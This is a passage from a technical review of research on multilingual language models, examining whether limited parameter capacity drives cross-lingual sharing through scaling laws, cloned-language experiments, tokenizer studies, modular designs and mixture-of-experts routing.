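A developer can add languages without increasing loss by enlarging the model, the training text or both. Longpre and colleagues calculated which combination takes the least computation. Quadrupling the number of languages takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, so each language gets about 68% (2.74/4) of the text it had before. A later summary by Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), also titled *ATLAS*, reports that doubling the number of languages takes 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the tokens.

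### How much the languages reuse

These figures also give a rough idea of how much the languages share parameters. Longpre and colleagues do not draw this inference or make the calculation that follows.

If the languages share nothing, each has N/K parameters of its own. The loss from limited size is then A / (N/K)^α = A K^α / N^α, so φ equals α and the ratio φ/α is 1. If additional languages took no capacity, φ and the ratio would both be 0. The ratio could exceed 1 if languages disrupted one another as well as competing for capacity.

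*ATLAS* does not print α for this fit, but the published figures imply it. To keep the loss unchanged when the number of languages grows by a factor r, the number of parameters must grow by r^(φ/α). With r = 4 and growth of 1.4,

φ/α = ln 1.4 / ln 4 ≈ 0.24,

which makes α about 0.45. The figures for twice as many languages give the same ratio. So, as far as model size is concerned, a language in a mixture of K does as well as it would alone in a model with N / K^0.24 parameters. For 50 languages in a model with a billion parameters, that is about 390 million parameters. If the languages shared nothing, it would be 20 million.

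The table applies these exponents to a model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of one language, as more languages are added with no increase in loss.

| Languages | Parameters needed | Parameters needed if languages shared nothing | Tokens needed per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| 4 | 1.4 billion | 4 billion | 13.7 billion |
| 16 | 2.0 billion | 16 billion | 9.4 billion |
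| 50 | 2.6 billion | 50 billion | 6.9 billion |

A model that fits 50 languages into 2.6 times the parameters needed for one can hardly have a separate copy of everything it does for each language. The last column also suggests that languages share parameters, because a language with its own separate parameters would learn nothing from text in the other 49 and would still need its full 20 billion tokens.

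The calculation may exaggerate the reuse, for two reasons. First, every model has a vocabulary table with a row of parameters for each of about 64,500 tokens. From the dimensions that Longpre and colleagues list, this table takes up 91% of the smallest model. A model trained only on English hardly uses the rows for Chinese or Hindi tokens. New languages can use those rows, so they seem to need little extra capacity even though they share nothing. The problem shrinks with size, and the table takes up less than 3% of the largest model's parameters. Second, the larger mixtures add languages with little available text, such as Bambara and Samoan. A model is trained on that text repeatedly, which the formula ignores, and the text may contain less to store.

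The calculation also does not measure concept features. Languages could reuse parameters for facts, copying names and numbers, or general grammatical processing. Facts alone might account for much of the reuse. In principle, a model could have one store of facts but ten features for smallness, and its φ would still be low.

The models might even be reusing fragments of words. Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much pairs of languages help or hurt each other in models with 2 billion parameters. On a scale where 0 means no effect and negative scores mean interference, pairs that use the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. They take this as a sign that transfer depends more on shared spelling and vocabulary than on deeper similarities. Chang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in their small models. For target languages with little text, the syntactic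 similarity of the added languages explained 24.2% of the variation in performance, and adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. If Longpre and colleagues are right, much of the measured transfer is not evidence for shared concepts. Chang and colleagues' result is more favourable to shared concepts, although syntactic similarity may partly reflect how closely the languages are related.

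The formula offers only a hint about why the models reuse parameters. If larger models kept more separate copies, additional languages should take up a growing share of their capacity, and φ should rise with model size. But a single φ fits models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters fairly well. Longpre and colleagues also found that language pairs that interfere in small models, such as English and Chinese, interfere less in larger ones, while pairs that help each other do so slightly more. This test could miss such copies, because a large model might have room for duplicates that barely affect its loss.

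### Too few parameters or too little text

A model trained on more languages usually gets less training in each, which could lower its scores even if it had enough parameters. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, tried to separate this effect from that of limited capacity. Lexical normalization means rewriting informal spellings, such as "tmrw", in standard form. Rahbar trained a model with 1.49 million parameters on one to twelve datasets, two of which mix a pair of languages. A score of 1 means the model makes every necessary correction and no mistakes, and 0 means it does no better than leaving the text alone. The average score over ten of the datasets peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell by 40%, to 0.191, with all twelve. The English score dropped from 0.384 when the model was trained on English alone to 0.088 with all twelve.

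On the other two datasets, Spanish and Italian, the model did more harm than good, but less so when it also trained on other languages. Rahbar suggests this may be because these datasets have the fewest corrections to learn from, about 550 and 920.

Rahbar then capped the total training data, so that a model for twelve languages had no more than a model for one. The decline grew to about 52%. Rahbar concludes that data volume is not the cause and that the languages are competing for one fixed-size model, but also lists three mechanisms that the design cannot separate: fewer effective parameters per language, less training exposure per language, and interference between the languages' representations.

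Less exposure to each language could explain much of the decline. Under the cap, each of the twelve languages gets only about a twelfth of the budget. Exposure may have fallen even without the cap, because Rahbar limited training to 8,000 steps of 256 words, or about 2 million words. That allows up to 58 passes through the English data, but only about 7 through all twelve datasets. Rahbar tested only one model size and did not try language-specific modules, a common remedy, so it is unclear whether more capacity would have prevented the decline.

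In much larger models, the curse of multilinguality nearly disappears when the amount of text in a language stays fixed. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. English always had 40 billion of these, and they divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With more weight on the smaller languages, it rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400, or by about 1%.

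The *ATLAS* formula predicts a larger effect than this, with sixteen times as many languages raising the loss from limited model size by about 36%. But the formula describes mixtures with equal amounts of text in each language, whereas in natural proportions the last languages added contribute very little text. The number of languages seems to matter less than how much text in other languages the model has to fit and the target language's share of the training text.

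Foroutan and colleagues also varied the amount of English in models with 1.1 billion parameters and 30 languages. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, increasing the share of English eventually left too little text for the other languages, and their loss began to rise once English exceeded about 40% of the total. When the other languages kept 90 billion tokens and English was added to them, their loss hardly changed, even with English at 60% of the total. That model trained on 225 billion tokens, or about 200 per parameter, which is several times the ratio for Chang and colleagues' largest models. The number of tokens per parameter therefore does not predict the harm on its own.

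The order in which languages were added also made little difference. Whether Foroutan and colleagues started training with English, with four major languages or with all the languages at once, the languages outside those four ended up with a similar loss. They still list models' finite capacity as one cause of the curse of multilinguality, along with data mixtures that amplify the effect of noisy text in low-resource languages.

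Several other studies suggest that the training mixture matters. Shaham and colleagues (2023), cited by Bafna and colleagues, found that in translation, a language's share of the training data is an important factor in interference, and that larger models reduce interference. He and colleagues (2024) proposed a scaling law based on model size, total text and the share of the mixture that goes to the target language's family, with no term for the number of languages. When Longpre and colleagues tested this law on mixtures they had not used for fitting, it explained about 70% of the variation in loss, compared with 82% for their own general law, which has separate terms for the languages that matter most to the target. On the largest models, however, the law from He and colleagues predicted loss less accurately than guessing the average.

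However, a helper language from another family can work about as well as a related one. Foroutan and colleagues found that English helped Slavic languages about as much as Russian did, as long as the helper language made up no more than half the training mixture. Russian helped slightly more when it made up at least 60% of the mixture and the Slavic languages had little text of their own.

*Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) compares an English model with models that add French, then German, then Spanish. The languages share the same material through machine translation, so sharing between them should be especially useful. All four models trained on 515 billion tokens, so each new language left less text for the others. Scores in English, French and German stayed stable. This would be expected if the models could reuse in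 one language what they had learned in another, but four European languages may also be too few to cause a noticeable shortage.

### Whether alignment rises

Translation between languages that were never paired in training offers some indirect evidence about alignment. Arivazhagan and colleagues trained their models only on translation into and out of English. To translate Belarusian directly into Russian, such a model has to represent the Belarusian text in a form it can also use to produce Russian. Their 102-language model scored higher than their 10-language model on five of the six unpaired combinations they compared. Belarusian to Russian rose from 36.3 to 50.3 BLEU, and Hindi to Finnish from 3.0 to 8.8. The sixth, French to Chinese, fell from 15.1 to 11.8.

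Arivazhagan and colleagues suggest that the tight capacity may have had a regularizing effect, discouraging overly specific solutions, which is close to the capacity explanation. But the 102-language model also trained on more relatives of these languages, such as Ukrainian, which could help with Belarusian and Russian whatever the model's size. Adding languages would also favour shared pathways if models come to rely on them because they are learned faster.

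Bafna and colleagues proved that the dimensions needed for good alignment grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. They also measured alignment in trained models, using small four-layer encoders (networks that turn a text into a single vector) and up to 100 languages. To measure alignment, they checked whether a text was closer to its translation than to any other text in the translation's language. To measure structure within a language, they compared each text's 20 nearest neighbours with those in a strong English model. They also tested how well the encoders filled in missing words.

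Bafna and colleagues repeated this in eight configurations, one for each combination of three choices. The total amount of text either stayed at 500 million tokens or grew with the number of languages. The languages had either equal amounts of text or amounts that reflected what is available. The scores covered either all the languages or only the ten with the most text.

| Total text | Division of text | Languages scored | Text per scored language as languages join | Did every measure get worse? |
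|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Equal | All | Falls | Yes |
| Fixed | Equal | Top ten | Falls | Yes |
| Fixed | Realistic | All | Falls | Yes |
| Fixed | Realistic | Top ten | Falls less | No |
| Growing | Equal | All | Stays the same | No |
| Growing | Equal | Top ten | Stays the same | No |
| Growing | Realistic | All | Falls on average | Yes |
| Growing | Realistic | Top ten | Stays the same | No |

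In four configurations, structure and alignment both got worse as languages were added, but each language also had less text. When a fixed total is split equally, each language gets 50 million tokens if there are ten languages and 5 million if there are a hundred. A model that has barely learned a language can't align it well with the others, however strong the pressure to share, so the decline is weak evidence against the prediction that more languages bring more sharing.

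The configurations that keep the amount of text per language fixed as languages are added are a fairer test. In these, increasing the number of languages up to tenfold caused no consistent deterioration, and some scores improved up to a point when each language had 50 million tokens. If pressure on capacity were the main cause of sharing, alignment should have risen markedly, and it didn't. The improvements that did occur are also hard to attribute to pressure, because the total amount of text grew with the number of languages. However, these scores compare whole texts. An encoder could place translations close together while computing much of their meaning separately, or it could share many features while language-specific ones keep the translations apart.

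Bafna and colleagues also looked at how compactly the encoders represented the language of a text. In their theoretical construction, the dimensions for language are few and separate from those for meaning. But in the only trained configuration where the scores held up across all languages, the differences between translations of the same text came to occupy about half the available dimensions. In every configuration, the directions that distinguished languages overlapped heavily with those that distinguished meanings. A shortage of parameters might still have led these encoders to share some computations, but it did not lead them to a representation close to the most compact one.

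## Experiments that change the capacity languages share

Adding languages to a model changes its training text as well as the capacity available to each language, so a more direct test of the capacity explanation keeps the languages the same and changes the capacity. Dufter and Schütze ran an early test of this kind in 2020 to check their proposal that multilingual BERT represents translations similarly because it has a limited number of parameters.

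### The Fake-English experiment

A model may keep two real languages apart simply because the languages differ. A cloned language, which differs from the original only in its symbols, rules out that explanation. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. It replaced every character of English Wikipedia with one that no other Wikipedia uses and called the result Fake-English. Dufter and Schütze changed the tokens instead. They added 2,048, the size of their English vocabulary, to each token's number, so token 195 became token 2,243. The model is never given the correspondence between these two tokens, but they occur in the same contexts equally often. Other researchers have since trained much larger models on clones.

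The training text was an easy-to-read English New Testament of 228,000 words and its Fake-English copy. The small model had 12 layers, 64 dimensions and just under a million parameters. The larger model also had 12 layers, but it had 768 dimensions, like the standard BERT model, and 88 million parameters.

To measure sharing, Dufter and Schütze took the model's vector for an English sentence and checked whether the nearest Fake-English sentence was its copy. They did the same for single words. They ran both checks in both directions, at the input layer and at layer 8, and averaged the four accuracies into a multilinguality score between 0 and 1.

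| Change to the set-up | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | .70 | .58 |
| Separate position embeddings for each language | .30 | .01 |
| Separate position embeddings and special tokens, no random word replacement | .12 | .00 |
| Fake-English sentences reversed | .01 | Not tested |

Enlarging the model alone had little effect. The drop from .70 to .58 came entirely from single words, where accuracy at layer 8 fell from .79 to .47. Sentence matching there stayed at .97.

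The large model had more than enough capacity to store the New Testament and its clone separately. The text uses 4,449 different words, so each word carries at most about 12 bits, and the two versions together contain at most 5.5 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model stores about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, which is how often these models saw the text. At that rate, the large model could have memorised both versions separately about 16 times over, while the small model could not have memorised even one. If a shortage of parameters were the only reason for sharing, the large model should have scored close to zero.

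It did so only when Dufter and Schütze also changed the position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the sentence. Normally the same vector marks the third token of an English sentence and the third token of a Fake-English one, so the two languages still share part of their input. Giving each language its own set of position embeddings removes this overlap. Enlarging the model alone lowered the score by .12, and separating the position embeddings alone lowered it by .40. With both changes the score was .01, lower than the .18 expected if the two losses added up.

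The third row of the table shows the result of removing two more links. Special tokens, such as the one that stands for a hidden word, are normally the same in every language. BERT's training also replaces some words with random ones, which puts Fake-English words into English sentences. Without any of these links, the large model kept the clones entirely apart, even when Dufter and Schütze trained it for two and a half times as long.

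So the small model learned the match between the clones with fewer hints than the large one. This is evidence that size and the available hints interact, but it doesn't show that limited capacity forces models to share. Dufter and Schütze list a limited number of parameters among the elements necessary for multilinguality, but a model without that limit still scored .58. This contradicts their claim, unless they mean only that multilinguality disappears when all the elements are missing.

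The reversed sentences show that a shortage of capacity is not sufficient either. Reversing a sentence keeps its words, each word's neighbours and the amount of information, so merging would have saved the small model nearly as many parameters as before. Yet its score fell to .01. Dufter and Schütze suggest that the position embeddings are the problem. The first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of the reversed one, whose position depends on the sentence's length.

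The models' fit to their training text raises another doubt about the capacity explanation. If sharing frees parameters that a small model badly needs, then small models that share less should predict worse. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a hidden word, with 1 meaning certainty. On the training text, the small model's perplexity was 9 in the original set-up, 10 without the three links and 11 with reversed sentences. Prediction was only slightly worse, even though sharing had almost vanished. Perhaps these models still reused parameters in a way that the score doesn't detect, since it compares vectors rather than the computations that produce them.

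Dufter and Schütze also tracked the score during training. In the small model, it rose while predictions on new text were still improving. In the large model, most of the rise came after the model had begun to overfit and its predictions on new text were getting worse. Dufter and Schütze think a larger model needs to use its parameters efficiently only later in training. But a model with 16 times the necessary room seems to have no reason to use them efficiently at any stage.

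The models also differed in more than capacity. Dufter and Schütze used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.002 for the small model and 0.0001 for the large one, and the slower learning could explain why alignment came late. If both models started with BERT's default initial weights, the signals inside the wider one would also have begun about 3.5 times as strong, because each unit adds up 12 times as many inputs and signal strength grows with the square root of that number. Saxe and colleagues found that large initial weights led to separate representations even when the architecture stayed the same, so how the two models started could account for part of the difference between them.

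Finally, it is unclear how far results from one short book carry over to other text. Dufter and Schütze also trained models on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia. Removing the three links lowered accuracy on Conneau and colleagues' sentence-reasoning test from 57% to 37% in German and from 45% to 38% in Hindi, where guessing gives 33%. But they used only models the size of standard BERT, because the small one performed poorly on real text, so they tested the effect of the links at this scale but not the effect of the number of parameters.

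The small Bible model's score also depended on whether the two languages had the same content. It fell from .70 to .25 when English and Fake-English each got a different half of the New Testament, although the model had just as many distinct sentences to fit. Translated text seems to matter much less in large models. For *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four English–Finnish models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with translation pairs making up between 0% and 5% of the tokens. All four models aligned the two languages about equally well by the end of training. The pairs may have sped up sharing early in training, and they slightly reduced the number of neurons specific to one language. The comparison with the Bible models is loose, because even the model without pairs was trained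 on sentences from the translation datasets, though not side by side.

### Depth and parameters varied separately

The two Bible models had the same depth, so comparing them cannot show whether depth matters. K and colleagues separately varied depth, the number of parameters and the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that combine information from different words). They trained each model on Fake-English and Russian Wikipedia text, then taught it the same sentence-reasoning task using only Fake-English examples and tested it in both languages.

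The last column of the table shows how much of the model's advantage over guessing carried over to Russian. It is calculated from the accuracies that K and colleagues report.

| Layers | Parameters | Fake-English accuracy | Russian accuracy | Advantage carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 million | 65.5% | 46.6% | 41% |
| 12 | 12 million | 71.3% | 56.3% | 61% |
| 12 | 30 million | 76.6% | 61.4% | 65% |
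| 12 | 133 million | 79.0% | 65.7% | 71% |
| 12 | 283 million | 79.6% | 65.4% | 69% |
| 1 | 139 million | 66.6% | 45.0% | 35% |
| 24 | 139 million | 78.9% | 67.6% | 75% |

In K and colleagues' experiments, transfer between languages improved as the models grew to 133 million parameters and then stayed about the same. If limited capacity caused sharing, transfer should have weakened as the models grew. Depth mattered more than size. A model with 12 layers and 12 million parameters transferred far better than one with a single layer and 139 million. The number of attention heads made no consistent difference. K and colleagues think deeper models are better at extracting the structure that languages share.

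None of these models had much spare capacity, however. They trained on about a gigabyte of text per language, or very roughly 240 million words in total. The largest model had about one parameter per word of training text, while even Dufter and Schütze's small model had about two. K and colleagues therefore showed that easing a capacity shortage does not reduce transfer, but not what happens when the shortage ends. Transfer is also an indirect measure of sharing, because it depends on how well the model has learned Russian.

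K and colleagues' other experiments also suggest that sharing depends on the training data. When they replaced English with Fake-English, which has no tokens in common with Spanish, Hindi or Russian, accuracy in those languages fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. When they heavily shuffled the words in the training sentences, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 53.6% in Russian and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. The model had the same number of parameters throughout, so these drops come from what it could learn about the languages' common structure.

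### When vocabulary is scarce

A model can also be short of vocabulary slots, each of which holds one token. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, fills these slots before training begins. If few slots hold German tokens, the tokenizer splits most German words into several tokens.

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, tested how this affects sharing. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had 64,000 slots, but von Rad and colleagues built some from text in 419 languages and others from text in 20, five or two. The fewer languages a tokenizer covered, the more slots were left for the languages that the model actually used.

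Alignment was higher when the partner language had more slots. Von Rad and colleagues measured alignment as the share of sentences that are closer to their own translation than to any other sentence, in both directions. The later layers scored highly with every tokenizer, so most of the improvement was in the first nine of the 16 layers. English–German alignment first reached 90% at layer 13 (counting from zero) with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language tokenizer.

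The models also used more of the same neurons in both languages to recall facts. For a question such as which European country has the most people, von Rad and colleagues found the 100 neurons that contributed most to the answer in English and the 100 that contributed most in German. They switched off each set in turn and measured how much less likely the correct German answer became. They subtracted the drop caused by switching off neurons for a different fact, since some neurons help with recall in general. They then divided the drop from the English set by the drop from the German set, which gives a score of about 1 if the two sets are interchangeable and 0 if they are unrelated.

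| Partner language | Score with the 419-language tokenizer | Score with the two-language tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| French | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Arabic | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Chinese was an exception. Its knowledge sharing hardly improved, and its alignment fell when the number of languages went from five to two. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters covers most written Chinese, so additional vocabulary slots go to longer strings that help less.

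Better tokenizers also produce better models, which might share more across languages for that reason alone. To check, von Rad and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 80 checkpoints, with vocabulary allocation and a measure of model quality as predictors. After accounting for quality, about three quarters of vocabulary allocation's effect on alignment remained, as did roughly half to two thirds of its effect on knowledge sharing. They call this a robustness check rather than proof. They trained only one model per configuration, all of the same size.

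The languages with the fewest slots were the least aligned, which runs against the general idea that scarcity produces sharing. But the capacity explanation is about a scarcity of parameters. Merging the features for "small" and "klein" frees parameters but doesn't add a slot, because the tokenizer has already fixed the list. A shortage of slots therefore creates no direct pressure to merge concepts. It can even delay merging, because the model has to assemble words from their pieces before it can represent what they mean. In line with this, von Rad and colleagues found that correct answers to factual questions became readable at earlier layers when the partner language had more slots.

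The results are still indirect evidence about the role of parameters. All the models had the same number of parameters, but not all of those parameters were useful. An embedding table with 64,000 rows of 2,048 dimensions contains about 131 million parameters, and a bilingual model with the 419-language tokenizer hardly uses the rows for the other 417 languages. It also has to use more of its early layers to assemble words. For both reasons, the bilingual models with this tokenizer had less usable capacity, and they shared less between languages.

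Von Rad and colleagues also compared each bilingual model with a single-language model that had seen the same amount of the target language. How much the second language helped or hurt prediction depended on the language pair and hardly at all on the tokenizer. Better tokenizers therefore increased sharing without increasing the benefit of training on two languages. If the additional sharing had freed parameters the models needed, that benefit should have grown, so either the models were not very short of parameters or the sharing freed too few to matter.

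### Giving each language its own parameters

From 2020 to 2024, several groups tried to reduce interference by giving languages their own parameters. If capacity pressure keeps languages aligned, relieving it should make them less aligned.

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, trained small eight-layer models, each on English and one of six other languages. These bilingual models usually did worse in the other language than models trained on it alone. Wang and colleagues then tried adding parameters in several ways. The table shows the models' scores, out of 100, for recognising names of people, places and organisations. For the transfer test, the models learned this task only in English.

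| Design | Trained and tested in the same language | Transfer from English |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shared bilingual model | 84.7 | 57.4 |
| Separate feed-forward layers for each language | 86.5 | 13.8 |
| Separate attention layers for each language | 84.8 | 16.7 |
| A small adapter for each language | 85.0 | 57.0 |
| A small adapter that both languages use | 84.8 | 57.8 |

Feed-forward layers process each token separately, while attention layers combine information from different tokens. An adapter is a small block of extra parameters between the existing layers. When languages had separate feed-forward layers, the models scored close to the 86.9 achieved by models trained on a single language, but transfer between languages collapsed.

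The collapse is weaker evidence for the capacity explanation than it looks. Separate layers add capacity, but they also make sharing impossible in those layers, because a neuron that processes only English text cannot be part of a shared feature. The test also put these models at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers on English examples of the task, which would have left the other language's own layers untrained for it. Separate attention layers did nearly as much damage as separate feed-forward layers, although they add only about half as many parameters in this design.

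The adapters separate the two effects better. Giving each language its own adapter added private capacity but left all the original layers shared, and transfer hardly changed. A shared adapter added capacity without making any part of the model private, and transfer rose slightly. Transfer also rose slightly in the three other tasks Wang and colleagues tried, where the pure capacity account predicts a fall. The adapters are small, though, so they relieve little of the pressure on capacity.

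Wang and colleagues think languages interfere because they are "fighting for model capacity", but one of their experiments suggests that storage is not the main problem. When they cut the French text from 16.2 million sentences to 100,000, the bilingual model had far less French to store, yet its English score for recognising names barely changed, from 78.6 to 78.4. Early in training, the adjustments that would improve English also partly conflicted with those that would improve French or Arabic, which could happen even in a model with parameters to spare.

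Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, extended private parameters to many more languages. Their model, X-MOD, has 270 million parameters that all languages share, plus a module of 7 million parameters for each language, spread over the model's 12 layers. With 60 languages, the modules contain 420 million parameters in total, more than the languages share. They compared X-MOD with a model in which all languages used the same module, so both models used the same number of parameters to process any given text.

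When Pfeiffer and colleagues increased the number of languages from 13 to 75, the fully shared model's predictions got worse, even when it saw as much text in each language as before. X-MOD's predictions stayed as good or, in some languages, improved. So the modules removed most of the interference, at least as measured by prediction.

The languages nevertheless stayed aligned. To test transfer, Pfeiffer and colleagues trained the shared parameters on a task in English, left the modules unchanged and then swapped the English module for another language's. This works only if the shared layers can use the other language's representations much as they use the English ones. With 60 languages, X-MOD averaged 73.5% on the sentence-reasoning test, against 72.5% for the fully shared model. For recognising names it scored 62.8 against 58.8, and in Swahili 73.4 against 57.2.

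X-MOD needed longer training before these advantages appeared. With only 13 languages and 125,000 training steps, it performed slightly worse than the shared model. Adding private parameters after the main training did not undo the interference.

X-MOD is good evidence that languages can remain aligned once the interference between them is gone. It doesn't show that a model would share features if it didn't have to, because the design sends every language through the same attention and feed-forward layers. The language-specific modules are also probably too small to hold a full separate copy of what those layers do.

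Cross-lingual expert models give each group of languages a complete model of its own. In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) trained copies of XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, separately on different groups of languages. With eight experts for 16 languages, average perplexity was 11.77, compared with 12.68 for one model trained on all 16 with the same total computation, and all 16 languages improved.

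Blevins and colleagues were surprised to find that 15 of the 16 languages did better when two languages shared an expert than when each had its own. A language with its own expert had all 1.7 billion parameters to itself, and the total amount of training text was the same. The exception was Swahili, which was paired with Vietnamese, an unrelated language. Having more parameters per language was therefore not an advantage over sharing them with a similar language. This fits the idea that sharing helps because each parameter is trained on more text, which would be useful even in a model with spare capacity.

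The experts provide less evidence about how sharing arises, because they all began as copies of a model that had already learned many languages together. Any shared features were therefore there from the start. Blevins and colleagues also did not measure whether the experts' representations diverged.

### Models that can choose

More recent work mostly uses mixture-of-experts models. Each expert is one of many alternative feed-forward blocks within a layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some developers still use language to guide this routing. *Group then Scale* (2025) adds language-specialised experts to an existing model and gets better results than further training without them. But *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that earlier successes of this kind do not show whether additional experts reduce the performance lost when languages are added,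 or improve a model by the same amount however many languages it covers.

Models whose routers learn from the text alone are more informative about the capacity explanation. Such a model could send English to one set of experts and Chinese to another, which X-MOD's shared layers did not allow. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) compares routers' choices of experts for English, Chinese and Arabic text. The choices are most alike in the middle layers and differ more near the input and the output. The paper notes that this agrees with 2025 work by Bandarkar and colleagues.

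*RA-MoE* (2026) finds that a model's choice of experts in the middle layers depends much more on the task than on the language. When a model solved the same type of mathematics problem in different languages, its choices overlapped about 8.4 times as much as between different tasks. The experts most associated with these problems received 18.4% of the routing weight in English, 18.3% in Chinese and 17.5% in Spanish. The comparison used problems that the model had solved in all three languages but not in Japanese, so it may overstate how similar the choices usually are.

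These results are hard to explain if models share only when the architecture forces them to. The routers could have used separate experts for different languages but sent them to the same ones, at the depths where other studies find the most language-independent representations. The models may still have been short of parameters overall, since even very large ones lack room for obscure facts. The sharing is also incomplete, so *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) adds a training penalty to pull the routing of other languages towards that of English in the middle layers. Two languages that use the same expert need not share features, because an expert contains many neurons and could process English with some and Chinese with others.

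## Experiments with two identical copies of one language

Cloned languages are also the clearest test of whether limited capacity makes models share features, including in models much larger than those of Dufter and Schütze. A model could process two copies of English with the parameters it needs for one, apart from the extra token vectors, without predicting either copy less accurately. If a shortage of parameters pushes models to merge features for English and Chinese, it should push them much harder to merge features for two copies of English.

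### Equal and unequal amounts of text

In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million parameters, not counting the token vectors, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. The researchers randomly assigned each sequence to one of two copies of English, which shared no tokens.

The researchers measured the benefit of training on several copies by each copy's token efficiency. This is the amount of text a single-language model would need to predict the copy as well as the multi-copy model does, divided by the amount of text the copy actually had. A value above 1 means the other copies helped, and a value below 1 means they did harm.

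| Training text | Perplexity on the second copy | Perplexity of a single-language model with as much text | Token efficiency of the second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, 50% each | 26.1 | 25.3 | 0.89 |
| Two copies, 90% and 10% | 32.8 | 48.4 | 2.08 |
| Ten copies, 10% each | 35.7 | 48.4 | 1.67 |
| Ten copies, 50% in the first | 33.4 | Not reported | 3.56 |

When the two copies had equal amounts of text, the shared model did worse on each than a separate model trained for half as long would have. When the amounts were unequal, the shared model did as well on the rarer copy as if that copy had twice as much text, and it did no worse on the more common one.

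Representations also became more alike when the amounts were unequal, with the cosine similarity between the vectors of matching tokens rising from 0.02 to 0.28. Schäfer and colleagues also compared gradients, the parameter changes that training computes for a passage and for its copy. The similarity between the gradients rose from 0.07 to 0.53, so learning from one copy had become much more useful for the other.

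Limited capacity can't explain this difference, since the models had the same number of parameters and the same total amount of text. The order of the text can matter too. In another run, the first copy supplied 90% of the text in the first half of training and 10% in the second half, so the two copies had equal amounts overall. Perplexity on the second copy fell from 26.1 to 24.4, while on the first it rose slightly to 26.5. With three times as much text, this schedule did better than an even mixture on both copies. Perhaps the model first learns to process the dominant copy, and connecting the other copy to that machinery is then easier than building more. Brinkmann and colleagues suggested something similar for models trained mostly on English.

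The results for ten copies support the capacity explanation more. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a model fitting this many languages may have to share its machinery between them. But each copy also had only a tenth of the text, and a language with little text has more to gain from the others. The rarer copy in the 90/10 mixture had just as little text and gained more, although its model had only two copies to fit.

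Longer training widened the difference between the even and 90/10 mixtures. In the even mixture, token efficiency fell from 0.89 to 0.73 with twice the text and to 0.64 with three times the text. Schäfer and colleagues think that capacity matters more in longer training, especially when representations are poorly aligned. If so, the copies didn't merge even as the pressure to merge grew. In the 90/10 mixture, the rarer copy's efficiency rose above 3 with twice the text. The benefit of unequal amounts was also larger in a model with 11 million parameters, as the capacity explanation would predict. But it was larger again in a model with 303 million, where that explanation would predict a smaller benefit.

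These findings held only partly for English and French. When the two languages had no tokens in common, efficiency in an even mixture was 0.85 for English and 0.82 for French. When French made up 10% of the text, its efficiency rose to 1.05, or to 1.27 if the languages used the same tokens for strings they had in common. A larger model increased the benefit, but longer training removed it. The representations of the two languages were no closer in the unequal mixture than in the even one, so Schäfer and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on whether imbalance makes real languages share more.

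The results depend heavily on where the copies appear. A companion study, *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), used the same model size and amount of text but chose between the two copies separately for each token, so every sentence mixed them. The two copies of a token ended up with similar vectors (average cosine about 0.8), and the model needed only about 17% more text than one with a normal vocabulary.

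The mixing probably matters because the two versions of a word then have the same neighbours, so training adjusts their vectors in similar ways from the start. When the copies never appear together, the two versions of "small" have no neighbours in common, so the model can't easily match them until it has matched most of the other tokens.

### Tracing invented facts

Perplexity measures how much the copies help each other overall, but not whether a model that learns a particular fact in one copy can use it in the other. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks, because it is impractical to count how often each real fact appears in a huge body of training text. For each invented fact, they generated 200 to 300 short documents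 per language, such as advertisements, news items and forum replies, and mixed them into the training text.

They divided the facts into 16 groups. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in language A and about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in language B, with one group for every combination. After training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions about the facts in both languages and fitted this formula:

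accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

The score for transfer from B to A is 100 × β_B / β_A. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in B helps the model answer in A as much as reading it in A does, and 0% means that it does not help. Dividing by β_A makes the scores comparable between models that differ in how well they learn facts in general. For each model, Gaber and colleagues report the average of the scores for the two directions.

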